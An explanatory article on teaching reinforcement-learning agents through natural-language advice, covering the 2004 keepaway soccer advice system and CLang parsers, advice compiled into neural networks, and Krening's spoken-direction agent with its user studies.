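# Coaching reinforcement-learning agents in natural language

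## Reinforcement learning, advice and the ways a sentence can reach an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Programmers normally write the function that computes the reward, so teaching an agent a new skill has usually required a programmer. Coaching in natural language is meant to let other people teach agents too. A coach tells the agent in ordinary sentences what to do, prefer or avoid, and part of the system converts the sentences into a form the agent can use.

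The idea goes back to *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), which proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could improve "merely by making statements to it". The speaker would need little knowledge of the program, but the statements were to be in a formal language, probably a part of predicate logic, not English.

### A maze with a key and a door

Suppose an agent stands in a maze of squares. An open door is two squares to its right, and a blue key is two squares directly above the door. The positions of the agent, key and door make up the state. The actions are moving up, down, left and right. Reaching the key earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and every other move earns 0. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

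Researchers describe such a problem as a Markov decision process ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T gives the probabilities that an action in one state leads to another, R is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The last idea in the maze example is action value. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If γ = 0.9 and the agent makes the best possible moves afterwards, moving up is worth 0.9³, about 0.73, because the reward arrives on the fourth move. Moving left adds two moves to the trip, so it is worth 0.9⁵, about 0.59. An agent that knew these values would only have to pick the action with the highest one.

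At the start it knows none of them. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms that Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, set out, corrects the estimate after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.5 and every estimate at zero, the value of the final move rises to 0.5 the first time the agent happens to reach the key. The value of the move before it stays at zero until the agent next passes that way, when it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23. The value estimates therefore spread back from the key by roughly one square per visit. For larger problems, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) puts the number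 of interactions required at millions or billions.

### Why a reward is a poor teacher

A coach watching the maze could spare the agent most of this wandering with one remark. *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same example, in which an agent in a poor position could reach a good one by going right and up towards a blue key. A reward scores states and actions the agent has already experienced, so it carries no information about the actions the agent did not take.

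The score also discards much of the information about an attempt. An attempt that ends one square short of the key and an attempt that never leaves the first corner both earn 0. *STRIDE* (2026) notes that when language models reason in steps, quite different errors can receive the same score, which gives the model no indication of where or why it went wrong. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, grant that reinforcement learning works remarkably well at scale, but they count a single bit of information per attempt in the usual training of such models. The problem is worst on tasks the model cannot yet solve, where nearly every attempt earns 0.

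A programmer could add a small reward for each step towards the key. This helps, but someone has to write code that measures progress, and Watkins and colleagues note that the rewards behind the field's best-known successes took a lot of expertise and instrumentation. Letting a person press "good" or "bad" avoids the programming, but the agent must still find the right action by chance before anyone can approve of it. People seem to find this frustrating. Najar and Chetouani cite experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal in which teachers who could only give praise or blame began using it to steer the agent's next action, which violated the learning algorithm's assumptions. Performance improved significantly once the teachers had a separate channel for guidance.

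### Advice, and how words get their meaning

Najar and Chetouani define advice as whatever a teacher can communicate without carrying out the task. This excludes demonstration, in which the teacher steers the agent or moves the robot's arm. A teacher can use advice to evaluate, command or describe. Advice can be general ("never go near doors") or specific to the current situation ("go up"). General advice stays useful in new situations, but to give it well, the teacher needs some understanding of the task, the environment and the agent's sensors. Saying "go up" requires much less understanding, but the agent has to work out whether the teacher said it because of the key or the door.

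An agent can't use either kind without grounding, the link between words and the objects, states and actions of its world. It has to connect "blue key" to one object in the maze, and "stay away from" has to change which moves it makes. A programmer can write these links by hand, but the coach then depends on the programmer again and has to use the programmer's chosen phrases. The agent can instead learn the links, and Najar and Chetouani describe methods that need quite different data. Some need sentences that annotators have paired with the correct commands. Others need only sentences paired with recordings of the task, which are easier to collect because an annotator can watch a recording and describe it. A few rely on trial and error, using a score for how well the agent did after interpreting the words in a particular way.

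Two designs for using a sentence are common. Semantic parsing translates the sentence into a formal expression that a computer can execute. A language-conditioned policy, π(a | s, ℓ), takes the text ℓ directly as input, along with the state s, to choose an action a. Luketina and colleagues found that earlier systems mostly used semantic parsing, and that deep learning had made language-conditioned policies common by 2019.

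Today's robots generally take the direct route. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) recounts how developers fine-tune such models into vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and an instruction to robot movements. The usual training method is behavioural cloning, a form of supervised learning in which the policy learns to copy actions recorded during demonstrations on robots. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, uses the name VLA only for systems that generate control commands directly, and excludes those that only pick from a list of ready-made skills.

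In the standard VLA set-up that *FoveaVLA* (2026) describes, the policy outputs a chunk of several future actions at once, and the controller executes some or all of them before the policy plans again. If someone corrects the robot during a chunk, the correction can change its movement only at the next planning step.

### Four places where a sentence can enter

Najar and Chetouani list four stages of learning at which advice can act: the reward function, the value function, the policy and the final decision. A slightly different division is more useful for sentences, because text can also be an input and produce training examples. Sentences can enter through the choice of action, the reward or value estimate, the policy's input, or the training data. An example of such advice is "head for the blue key but stay away from the door", spoken to the agent in the maze.

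**The choice of action.** The simplest translation of a suggestion is a direction. The key is two squares right and two squares up, so the offset is (2, 2), or (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length one. The agent can favour moves in that direction without changing its policy. It then learns only from the rewards that follow, so a bad suggestion may waste an attempt without becoming part of the policy.

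An arrow is also easy to ground because it has two numbers and no vocabulary, and following a direction is far simpler than solving a maze. But (0.71, 0.71) covers only the first half of the sentence. Moving up and moving right match it equally well, and moving right leads to the door. A coach who cares about the door must work out a safe route, send (0, 1) now, and send (1, 0) two moves later. The agent receives these directions without the reasons for them, so the coach has to send new arrows if the door moves.

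**The reward or value estimate.** A formal rule can hold both halves of the sentence:

- If a move shortens the distance to the blue key, prefer it.
- If the door is within two squares in the direction of a move, avoid that move.

Some systems add a constant to an action's value when a rule favors the action and subtract one when a rule is against it. With a constant of 0.2, the value of moving up rises from 0.73 to 0.93. The value of moving right gains 0.2 for the key, loses 0.2 for the door and stays at 0.73, so the agent goes up. Unlike the arrow, the rules apply wherever the agent and the door are. But somebody has to build the parser and decide in advance what the rules can mention, and "Tread quietly" can't be translated if the formal language has no term for noise.

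The sentence can also be translated into weights on features, which add up to a reward of w₁ if the agent is at the key plus w₂ if it is on or next to the door. The wording implies that w₁ is positive and, because of "stay away", that w₂ is negative, but it doesn't specify their sizes, which can change the agent's route. Suppose w₁ is 1 and walls leave two ways to the key. One takes four moves through the doorway, with three squares on or beside the door, and the other takes six moves and stays well clear of it. With γ = 0.9, the agent takes the longer way only if the penalty per square exceeds about 0.05.

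More feedback can narrow the range of possible reward weights. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) maps which weights remain possible after different kinds of feedback. An emergency stop adds one linear constraint, while a demonstration adds much more, so demonstrations did best when examples were few. With unlimited data, comparisons between attempts became more informative. The paper does not test free-form speech, which would first have to be translated into constraints.

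**The policy's input.** Here the agent receives the sentence itself, usually as a sequence of numerical codes computed by a language model. No designer has to choose the predicates or features, and the agent receives the whole warning about the door. Whether the warning has any effect depends on what the policy learned in training. Grounding is also harder, because the number of possible instructions multiplies with every added noun, colour and relation. Luketina and colleagues compare "go north" with "go to the blue ball south west of the green box". An arrow can also be given to the policy as input. Watkins and colleagues treat advice as one more observation, in a scheme they call a coaching-augmented Markov decision process.

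Work on language models divides in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) separates methods that turn verbal feedback into reward functions from methods that condition the policy on the feedback.

Advice can reach an agent through its training data. Suppose the agent walks right, into the doorway, and the coach comments afterwards. A policy that can interpret advice can process the recording again with the comment attached and replace "right" with "up" as the correct action for the first square. Behavioural cloning on the corrected recording then trains a second policy, which never receives the comment. Language can also be used to select which recorded attempts are good enough to copy.

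### Advice for one attempt and advice that lasts

The older way to sort this research is by whether the task needs language. Luketina and colleagues call a problem language-conditional when the words are part of the task, as when an instruction names the goal, and language-assisted when the agent could in principle succeed without them. The maze is language-assisted if there is a reward at the key with or without the words. *Select-to-Act* (2026) still uses this division. However, the division doesn't cover how long a sentence's effect lasts, which may matter more to a coach.

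*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by when they use language and what the language modifies. Language as a *grounding signal* defines the task before any policy runs, as in "You are in a room with two doors." Grounding here covers goals, states, actions and rewards, not only the link between words and things. Language as *deliberative feedback* arrives while the agent is working and does not change its parameters. For example, "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4" redirects one answer but has no effect on the next task. Language as a *learning signal* changes the parameters. "Response A is better than B because it addresses the edge case" becomes a training pair, and the model behaves differently from then on.

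The same sentence can be used in any of these ways. "Stay away from the door" may be part of the task description, correct an agent halfway through the maze, or supply an example for the next round of training. Tayal and colleagues treat persistence as the key distinction, which is useful but less clear when an agent has memory. The agent can store a coach's remark as a note and consult it the following week with no change to its parameters. The survey classes such notes as deliberative feedback, treating them as an extension of the single attempt. For the coach, however, the advice has lasted, at least until the agent loses the note or fails to look it up.

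For any system said to learn from a coach, it helps to ask who spoke, what the coach could say, and what the agent received after the translation. Luketina and colleagues found that most of the work they surveyed used synthetic sentences from simple templates, and many experiments replace the person with a scripted coach, a program that computes correct advice from knowledge the agent lacks. Success with such a coach shows that the agent can use good advice, but not whether a person with no technical training would give any. The coach may be limited to compass directions or sentences from a fixed grammar, or may be free to say anything.

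Good behaviour under coaching is weak evidence of what an agent can do once the coach has left. When Song and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to conversations with feedback, the models got better at second attempts, made after a critique, but improved little on first attempts.

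## Simulated soccer, 2004: English sentences translated into rules

The two rules in the maze, each worth 0.2 for or against a move, are a small version of a system for simulated soccer. In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) wanted a person to watch a team of learning players and advise them in English. A parser would turn each sentence into a formal rule, which the players would take into account while they kept learning from reward. The advice could be rough, since the players could correct it from experience.

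### Three keepers and two takers

Kuhlmann and colleagues used keepaway, a simplified game played in the RoboCup simulator, where research groups pit teams of software players against each other. Three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers on a field 20 metres square. An episode ends when the takers get the ball or it leaves the field. The keepers receive a fixed positive reward for each time step until then, so their total reward depends only on how long they keep possession.

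Only the keeper with the ball makes decisions. It can hold the ball, pass to the nearer teammate or pass to the farther one. Its teammates follow a fixed routine of fetching the ball or getting open for a pass, and both takers run at the ball. The players start with skills for holding and passing that an earlier RoboCup team programmed, so the keepers only have to learn when to use each one. The simulator adds random noise to everything the players perceive and do.

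The keeper chooses an action based on 13 numbers. Eleven are distances between players or from a player to the centre of the field, and the other two are angles that show how close a taker is to the line of each possible pass. The learning program converts these numbers into about 40,000 on-off features, of which about 400 are on at once. For each action, it adds up the learned weights of the features that are on. The sum is the action's value, an estimate of how long the episode will last if the keeper chooses it. The learning algorithm, Sarsa, is closely related to Q-learning, but it corrects each estimate towards the value of the action the keeper actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the value of the best action available.

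### One sentence, four substitutions

For the formal rules, the researchers used CLang (short for Coach Language), an existing language from the RoboCup Coach Competition. Entrants in that competition advised players that other groups had written, so everyone needed a common notation. Each CLang rule is an if-then statement with a condition, such as who has the ball or where it is, and a directive, which names some players and an action they should take or avoid.

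Kuhlmann and colleagues give the example "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10." The parser has a stock of transformation rules, each of which swaps a phrase for a piece of CLang. Four of them are enough for this sentence:

1. "player N has the ball" becomes a CONDITION, `(bowner our {N})`, where "bowner" stands for ball owner. The sentence is now "If CONDITION, player 2 should pass to player 10."
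2. "pass to player N" becomes an ACTION, `(pass {N})`. That leaves "If CONDITION, player 2 should ACTION."
3. "player N should ACTION" becomes a DIRECTIVE, `(do our {N} ACTION)`. That leaves "If CONDITION, DIRECTIVE."
4. "If CONDITION, DIRECTIVE" becomes a complete RULE.

Putting the player numbers back gives `((bowner our {2}) (do our {2} (pass {10})))`. The labels in capitals come from CLang's own grammar. They save a lot of work because the fourth substitution applies to any condition and any directive, however the coach worded them.

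A programmer could write all the substitutions by hand, but that takes a great deal of labour. Kate, Wong and colleagues (2004), in *Learning Transformation Rules for Semantic Parsing*, built a program, SILT, that learns them from English sentences paired with their CLang translations. SILT starts by treating whole sentences as patterns. It then compares patterns for the same piece of CLang and keeps what they share. One of their examples starts from these two sentences, in which SILT has already replaced the player numbers and places with labels:

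- "During a penalty kick position player N at REGION."
- "the position of player N should be at REGION", after an opening clause about where the ball is.

Both contain "position", "player N" and "at REGION", in that order. The shared pattern is "position <1> player N <2> at REGION", where each bracketed number is the most words allowed in that gap. SILT scores each candidate pattern by its length minus 0.4 for every gap word, which favors long patterns with small gaps. This one has five elements and three gap words, so its score is 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 3.8. The program uses no knowledge of English grammar. It keeps loosening its patterns until they begin to match sentences whose translations don't contain that piece of CLang.

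### Where the sentences came from

To create training sentences, the researchers had people translate CLang statements into English. Teams had produced the statements for the 2003 Coach Competition. Kuhlmann and colleagues report 500 statements. Kate and colleagues, in a more detailed account, report that four annotators translated 560 and that the experiment used only the 300 shortest, because long CLang expressions turned into confusing English. The sentences averaged nearly 19 words.

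Every sentence in the collection had a CLang equivalent before anyone wrote it, but a coach speaking in their own words might shout "spread out" or "wake up", which may not have one. Kuhlmann helped with the annotation, so not all the annotators were outsiders. The researchers did extend the formal language in a few places where English was more convenient, adding expressions for phrases like "all our players except player 4".

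Kate and colleagues tested SILT ten times, each time on a different tenth of the sentences after training it on the other nine tenths. It translated 37.6% of the new sentences completely and correctly, which Kuhlmann and colleagues round to about a third. Of the complete translations it produced, 91.1% were correct. So out of 100 new sentences, SILT would have translated about 38 into correct rules and 3 or 4 into wrong ones, and produced no usable rule for about 59.

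Kate and colleagues defend this balance by arguing that a wrong rule can make the team play worse, whereas a missing rule gives the players no advice. That is sensible for the team, but a coach would probably give up if the system failed to translate their advice more than half the time. Many of the failures were near misses, with output that matched 76.1% of the pieces in the correct translations. One wrong substitution early on can leave wording that no later pattern fits. Unfamiliar phrasing explains only some of the failures, because SILT translated just 49.3% of its own training sentences completely correctly.

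### A bonus of two

The other half of the project starts from rules already in CLang. Kuhlmann and colleagues left the learning program as it was and put an "advice unit" beside it. Whenever the keeper has to choose, the unit checks each rule's condition against the current state of play. If the condition holds, the unit adds 2.0 to the value of an action the rule recommends, or subtracts 2.0 from one it warns against:

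Q(s, a) = learned value(s, a) + advice(s, a)

The advice unit reads the full state of the game, so a rule can use information that is missing from the keeper's 13 numbers. This only works if the unit can determine when a rule's condition is true. Players in the simulator normally see only a 90-degree cone, so "no opponents are near" would look true even with an opponent close behind the keeper. The researchers therefore gave the players all-round vision for these experiments.

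A bonus changes the keeper's decision only when it is larger than the gap between the recommended action and the best alternative. Suppose, using invented numbers in seconds of expected possession, that a keeper values holding the ball at 8.5, passing to the nearer teammate at 9.6 and passing to the farther one at 7.0. Without advice, it passes to the nearer teammate. Now suppose a rule adds 2.0 to the value of holding whenever no opponent is within 8 metres. If the closest taker is 9 metres away, holding rises to 10.5 and the keeper holds. If the taker comes within 8 metres, the bonus disappears and the keeper passes. If the keeper had valued holding at only 7.0, the bonus would have raised it to 9.0 and the keeper would still have passed.

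The keeper unlearns bad advice through the same sum. If holding really brings only 8.5 seconds, the keeper's estimate of 10.5 was 2 too high. With a learning rate of 0.5, the correction lowers the learned value by 1, to 7.5. The total is now 9.5, just below the 9.6 for the pass, so the keeper goes back to passing although the rule is still in force. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), which introduces a different way of using spoken advice, describes this as learning biased values that negate the advice, and contrasts it with a design in which a coach can overwrite old advice with new.

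If the coach later withdraws a rule that favors holding, the keeper will undervalue holding, whether the advice was good or bad. If the advice was bad, the learned value of holding settles near 6.5 after enough bad experiences, because 6.5 + 2 = 8.5. Without the rule, that value is 2 too low until the keeper learns it afresh. If the advice was good and holding really brings 10.5 seconds, the total was right from the start, so the learned value stays at 8.5 and the keeper would return to passing without the rule. Kuhlmann and colleagues kept each rule active for the whole of a run, so their results don't show how the keepers would have played once the advice was gone.

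### Four pieces of advice

The researchers wrote four rules, which they describe as "first thoughts" from watching the keepers train and noticing their faults, such as passing too often when no taker was close enough to be a threat. They ran the learner five times with each rule, from different random starting points, and compared the results with five runs without advice.

| Advice | Rule | Result |
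|---|---|---|
| Hold | If no opponents are within 8 metres, hold the ball | Consistently longer possession, but no faster learning |
| Quadrant | Pass to a teammate in a different quarter of the field if that quarter has no opponents | Longer possession, but no faster learning |
| Lane | Pass to a teammate if no opponent is in the triangular lane between you | Longer possession, by a smaller margin |
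| Edge | Don't pass to a teammate if you are both in the same 5-metre strip along a side | No consistent benefit, though one run seemed to gain |

Three of the four rules helped, which is encouraging for advice that nobody had tuned. But the evidence is thin, because there were only five runs and the paper presents learning curves without averages or significance tests.

With the Hold and Quadrant rules, the keepers took just as long to learn but ended up playing better. Advice would be expected to help most at the start, and Kuhlmann and colleagues say the lack of a speed-up surprised them. One possible explanation is that a rule can use information the learner doesn't have. The 13 numbers don't include which quarter of the field a player is in, so the Quadrant rule adds something new, while the two passing angles already cover much of what the Lane rule looks for. But this doesn't explain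 why Hold worked well, since it needs only the distance to the nearest taker, which is one of the 13 numbers. Perhaps Hold helped by making the keepers try holding more often, so that they learned how useful it was.

Kuhlmann and colleagues did not test bad advice separately. The design implies that an agent can unlearn such advice, but their talk slides list unlearning and faster learning as future enhancements.

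No English reached the keepers either. The researchers scored the parser on how well it translated the competition statements. They acted as the coaches in the soccer experiments and wrote the keepaway rules themselves in CLang. The Hold rule, for example, was a condition that no opponents be within 8 metres of the player, followed by the directive `(do our {0} (hold))`. In 2004 they had a parser that could translate some coaching sentences and a learner that could benefit from some rules, but Kuhlmann and colleagues report no experiment in which the parser's output went to the learner. The last line of their slides lists mapping English to CLang as future work.

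### When two rules disagree

Kuhlmann and colleagues also ran the learner with two or more rules at once. The keepers usually still did better than with no advice, but worse than with a single rule. The researchers suggest that rules recommending different actions at the same moment cancel each other out.

Two rules can cancel each other out. The invented keeper from before values holding at 8.5 and the nearer pass at 9.6. No taker is within 8 metres, so the Hold rule adds 2 to holding. The lane to the nearer teammate is open, so the Lane rule adds 2 to that pass. The totals are now 10.5 and 11.6. The pass still leads by 1.1, so the keeper does what it would have done without a coach. Such clashes are probably common, because passing lanes tend to be open when the takers are far away. Rules can also conflict on a single action. If the lane is open but both players are in the same edge strip,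 the pass gains 2 from one rule and loses 2 to the other.

A human listener would easily work out that a coach who says "hold the ball if nobody is near you" and "pass if there's an open lane" most likely means that the keeper should hold until pressed and then look for a lane. The advice unit cannot rank the rules, and every rule has a weight of 2.0. A coach could write the exception into the second rule ("if an opponent is within 8 metres and the lane is open, pass"), but would first have to work out which rules clash, which is close to programming.

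### Advice built into the network

Kuhlmann and colleagues had hoped that the benefits of several pieces of advice would add up, as they had in earlier work at the University of Wisconsin, where their co-author Jude Shavlik worked. That work, described in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996), let an observer watch an agent and make suggestions at any point in its training. The system compiled each suggestion into the neural network that the agent used to estimate the values of its actions.

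Lecture notes by Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, describe a 1994 version of the method, in which the agent plays a video game with enemies, obstacles and rewards to collect. One suggestion is to move east and then north when an enemy is near and to the west and an obstacle is near and to the north. The system adds a hidden unit that switches on when both conditions hold and raises the value of moving east. Another connection records that the plan has started, which raises the value of moving north on the next step. The language could also express loops, such as pushing and moving east until the agent is no longer surrounded.

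Installed advice is stored as ordinary network weights. Later learning can change any of them, so the agent can weaken a suggestion or shift the conditions under which it applies. A keeper in the soccer system, by contrast, could only learn values that offset a rule, because the rule's own numbers, 8 metres and 2.0, were fixed.

In Nandivada's summary, agents trained for 3,000 episodes without advice averaged a total reward of 1.32. Agents that received one of four sets of advice after 1,000 episodes, and then trained for another 2,000, averaged between 1.72 and 2.01. Final performance was about the same whether the advice came at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000. Advice on eliminating enemies raised the average number captured from 0.15 to 0.44, and advice on escaping when surrounded raised survival time from 32.7 to 46.2 steps.

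Refining the advice seems to have helped. According to the abstract of Maclin's 1995 thesis, published by the University of Wisconsin Machine Learning Research Group, agents that kept adjusting their advice did better than agents that used it unchanged. Maclin and Shavlik also found that a second round of advice could bring further gains.

But the observer had to write these suggestions in a small programming language, with conditions, loops and predefined terms such as "OKtoPushEast". The English parser was meant to remove that requirement.

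### Better parsers for the same language

Parsing improved steadily after 2004. *Learning to Transform Natural to Formal Languages* (Kate, Wong and Mooney, 2005) presented a published version of SILT and reported that it was more accurate overall and faster than earlier methods, both on CLang and on questions to a database of US geography. The same group then built three statistical parsers, which *Learning for Semantic Parsing* (Mooney, 2007) compared on 300 CLang statements. This time the researchers picked the statements at random, and the English versions were longer, averaging 22.5 words.

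Ge and Mooney (2005) introduced Scissor, the first of the three, in *A Statistical Semantic Parser that Integrates Syntax and Semantics*. Scissor analyses a sentence's grammar and meaning together, labelling every phrase for both. Wasp uses methods from machine translation, in effect treating CLang as a foreign language. It translated a larger share of the soccer sentences correctly than SILT had. Krisp learns to recognise which stretches of English correspond to each of the 133 productions in CLang's grammar.

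Mooney plots each parser's accuracy against the number of training sentences, without giving a single figure for each, and judges all three to be quite accurate after a modest amount of training. Scissor generally did best, especially on long sentences, but someone had to prepare a fully labelled grammatical tree for every sentence it trained on. Krisp coped best with noise. When the researchers garbled sentences (from the database set or elsewhere) to imitate speech-recognition errors, its accuracy fell more slowly than that of the others, which would matter for a coach who talks instead of typing. Ge and Mooney (2009) later made further improvements in *Learning a Compositional Semantic Parser using an Existing Syntactic Parser* by starting from an off-the-shelf grammatical parser.

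All these scores measure whether a translation matches the CLang original, not whether a player who received it would keep the ball for longer. A small error in a rule could matter a lot on the field or not at all. Each parser also needed hundreds of sentences paired with formal translations, and a new game with a new formal language would need a new set. Language models that write code from feedback have since removed much of that work.

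Mooney also suggested a way to catch mistranslations. The group had run Wasp in reverse to produce English from formal statements. When a sentence had several possible readings, the system could translate each one back into English and ask the user to pick the right one. The answer would become a new training example. Mooney was thinking mainly of people querying databases, but a soccer coach who can't read CLang also needs to know what the players have been told.

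## Spoken directions from people with no technical training, 2018

A coach of the soccer keepers had to state exact conditions, such as an opponent within 8 metres. In a system developed by Samantha Krening, then a doctoral student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, the coach only has to watch the agent play and say "up", "down", "left" or "right". The system is called *Newtonian Action Advice* because it treats each spoken direction as a push. The agent keeps going that way until "friction" uses up the push. Krening expected coaches to find this familiar, since people with no training in physics still know roughly what a thrown ball will do.

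### From a spoken word to a move

The agent plays Radiation World, a small grid game in which it has to find an injured person and bring them to the exit while avoiding a radiation leak. The system handles a spoken direction as follows:

1. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text. Krening had linked each of the four words to one of the agent's moves, so the text needs no parsing.
2. The agent makes the move at once, even if its own learning favours another.
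3. It repeats the move until it has followed the direction for a set number of steps, S, or the coach says something new.
4. It stores the direction for the state in which the coach spoke. It also stores it for each state it passes through while the direction lasts, unless that state already has an entry.
5. When the agent returns to one of these states later, it follows the stored direction. If the coach says something different there, the new direction replaces the old one.
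6. In states without advice, the agent chooses for itself using Bayesian Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that keeps a probability distribution for the value of each action instead of a single estimate.

The designer sets how long a direction lasts with a short formula:

S = Δt × U

Here Δt is the desired time in seconds between pieces of advice, and U is the number of steps the game makes per second. *Newtonian Action Advice* suggests starting with a Δt of 2 to 8 seconds and never going below half a second, because the coach might not notice the agent following advice so briefly. In a game that makes two steps per second, a direction meant to last 2.5 seconds gives S = 5. The coach can then say "down, right" to move the agent five steps down and five steps right. If each word lasted only one step, the same route would take ten commands.

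When a scripted coach gave only those two pieces of advice, the agent completed the rescue in 10 steps in every episode, for a reward of 102, but its route ran next to the radiation. With four pieces of advice (right, down, left, right), the agent took a safer route of 12 steps, for a reward of 100.

The two-point difference matters because an agent that put reward first would eventually abandon the safer route. Krening argues that coaches would then feel the agent had ignored them. In this system a stored direction always outranks the learned values, so the agent keeps to the coach's route. Unlike a soccer keeper, though, the agent can't unlearn a bad direction, so the coach has to notice the mistake and correct it. A spoken direction also can't express "stay away from the radiation", and neither could the arrow in the maze or the two-dimensional vectors that later agents received.

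### Praise and criticism

Krening compared the system with policy shaping, a way of learning from "right" and "wrong" that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013). Earlier systems usually converted such comments into rewards. Policy shaping treats them as evidence about which action is best. It needs an estimate, C, of how often the coach's comments are correct. If Δ is the number of "right" comments on an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is a good one, taken by itself, is:

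C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94 and one "wrong" gives 0.2. The method then compares the actions, assuming that only one is best, and multiplies the result by the probabilities from the agent's own experience.

Suppose the agent has four possible moves and no preference among them, and the coach says "wrong" after it goes left. With C = 0.8, the formulas lower the chance of going left from 25% to about 8% and raise the others to about 31% each. If the coach instead says "right" after the agent goes up, the chance of going up rises only to about 57%, so the agent could easily choose another move next time.

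Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a table of correct moves in place of a human coach. When the simulated coach commented on every move and was always right, policy shaping beat three methods that convert comments into rewards. It also beat them when only 55% of the comments were correct.

Krening's simulation gave both agents advice from the same table. One agent received the direction itself, while the policy-shaping agent received praise if its move matched the table and criticism if it didn't. The agent that received directions 20% of the time learned faster than the one that received comments 98% of the time, partly because a direction carries more information. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues point out in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that choosing one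 of n actions conveys log₂ n bits, so a choice of four directions conveys two bits and a yes or no conveys one. The gap in the simulation looks larger than that, probably because the agent follows a direction immediately and again on later visits.

### Twenty-four coaches

Krening and Karen Feigh, an aerospace engineer at the same university, then recruited 24 people aged 18 to 62. None was an expert in machine learning, and they included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran. Each person trained both agents by voice, half starting with one agent and half with the other, and stopped when the agent behaved as intended or when they no longer wanted to continue. After training each agent, they rated the experience from 0 to 10 on five measures. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if people's experience of the two agents were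 the same.

| Measure | What the coach rated | Better agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | How frustrating the training was | Directions | 0.005 |
| Transparency | How clear the agent's use of feedback was | Directions | 0.00001 |
| Immediacy | How quickly the agent responded | Directions | 0.000002 |
| Perceived intelligence | How smart the agent seemed | Directions | 0.0001 |
| Perceived performance | How well the agent did the task | Directions | 0.035 |

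The agent that took directions also needed less training time, earned more reward and finished episodes in fewer steps. The number of comments people gave did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = 0.26). A study of 24 people is too small to establish that the numbers were statistically equal, as *Newtonian Action Advice* claims, but there is no sign that people got better results by talking more.

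*The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018), a set of slides on the study, quotes some of the coaches. One felt "powerless to direct future actions" while giving praise and criticism, especially when the agent was about to jump into the radioactive pit. Another did not understand what the agent did with the comments. Georgia Tech's news item *How Will People Teach Robots in the Future?* (2018) adds that people liked seeing the agent adjust as they spoke. People did not mention training time or reward when explaining their frustration.

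### Was it the directions or the four words?

The comparison is confounded because the agents also differed in how they interpreted speech and how firmly they followed the coach. The direction agent understood four words, while the other accepted free speech, such as "Good job" or "You're wasting time". Sentiment analysis software trained on film reviews classified each remark as praise or criticism, and when the software misread one, the agent received the opposite of what the coach meant. Four short words are harder to misinterpret, so some of the frustration may have come from misunderstood speech and not from the limits of praise and criticism. A third agent that accepted only "good" and "bad" would have separated some of these effects.

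Bignold and colleagues used key presses instead of speech. Twenty students with no experience of machine learning coached a simulated car that had to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. Ten students pressed one of two keys to approve or disapprove of the car's last action, and the other ten did so to recommend left or right. The students who gave directions intervened on almost twice the share of steps, and their advice was more accurate. They also rated the agent as better at following advice, but the p-value was 0.1146. Bignold and colleagues called this significant only after setting their threshold at exactly that value, instead of the usual 0.05.

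These results suggest that the kind of feedback matters even when the controls are equally simple. But the researchers had told all the students the best strategy beforehand, and in Radiation World the coaches could see the whole map. Directions are useful when the coach knows the answer, but someone who can recognise a good result and can't plan a route might do better with praise and criticism. Neither study tested this.

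Feigh and Krening ran a second study in which another 24 novices trained four agents with the same four spoken words. One agent followed each direction for five steps, another followed it for a single step, a third obeyed only some of the time, and the last waited two seconds before obeying. People found the five-step agent the least frustrating and the delayed agent the most frustrating. Changing only how the agents responded to the words was therefore enough to change how people felt about coaching them.

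Some of these preferences depend on the task. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (2021), Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues had novices use arrow keys to guide similar agents through Minecraft mazes that they could only partly see. An agent that obeyed 60% of the time was still unpopular. The two-second delay was no longer a serious problem, and in a maze with water hazards it caused the least frustration, perhaps because it gave people time to think. In a maze without hazards, the five-step agent did not save its coaches any work. Srivastava and colleagues suspect people kept interrupting it to change direction.

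### Why the simulated coach misjudged long-lasting advice

Taken at face value, one of Krening's simulations had seemed to show that agents learn a worse policy when they follow each direction for five steps instead of one. The scripted coach had a correct direction for every square and a 20% chance of giving it at each step. Agents using the five-step setting did better at first, but in later episodes they earned less reward and took more steps than agents using the one-step setting.

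The fault was in the scripted coach. A direction that lasts five steps can carry the agent into a wall, and the agent stores that direction for the square beside the wall. It then keeps pushing against the wall until the script issues another direction. A person watching would say "right" almost immediately, but the script issues directions at random and cannot detect that the agent is stuck. People who say little also tend to give the advice that matters most, as in the two-word rescue, whereas the script spreads its advice across the route.

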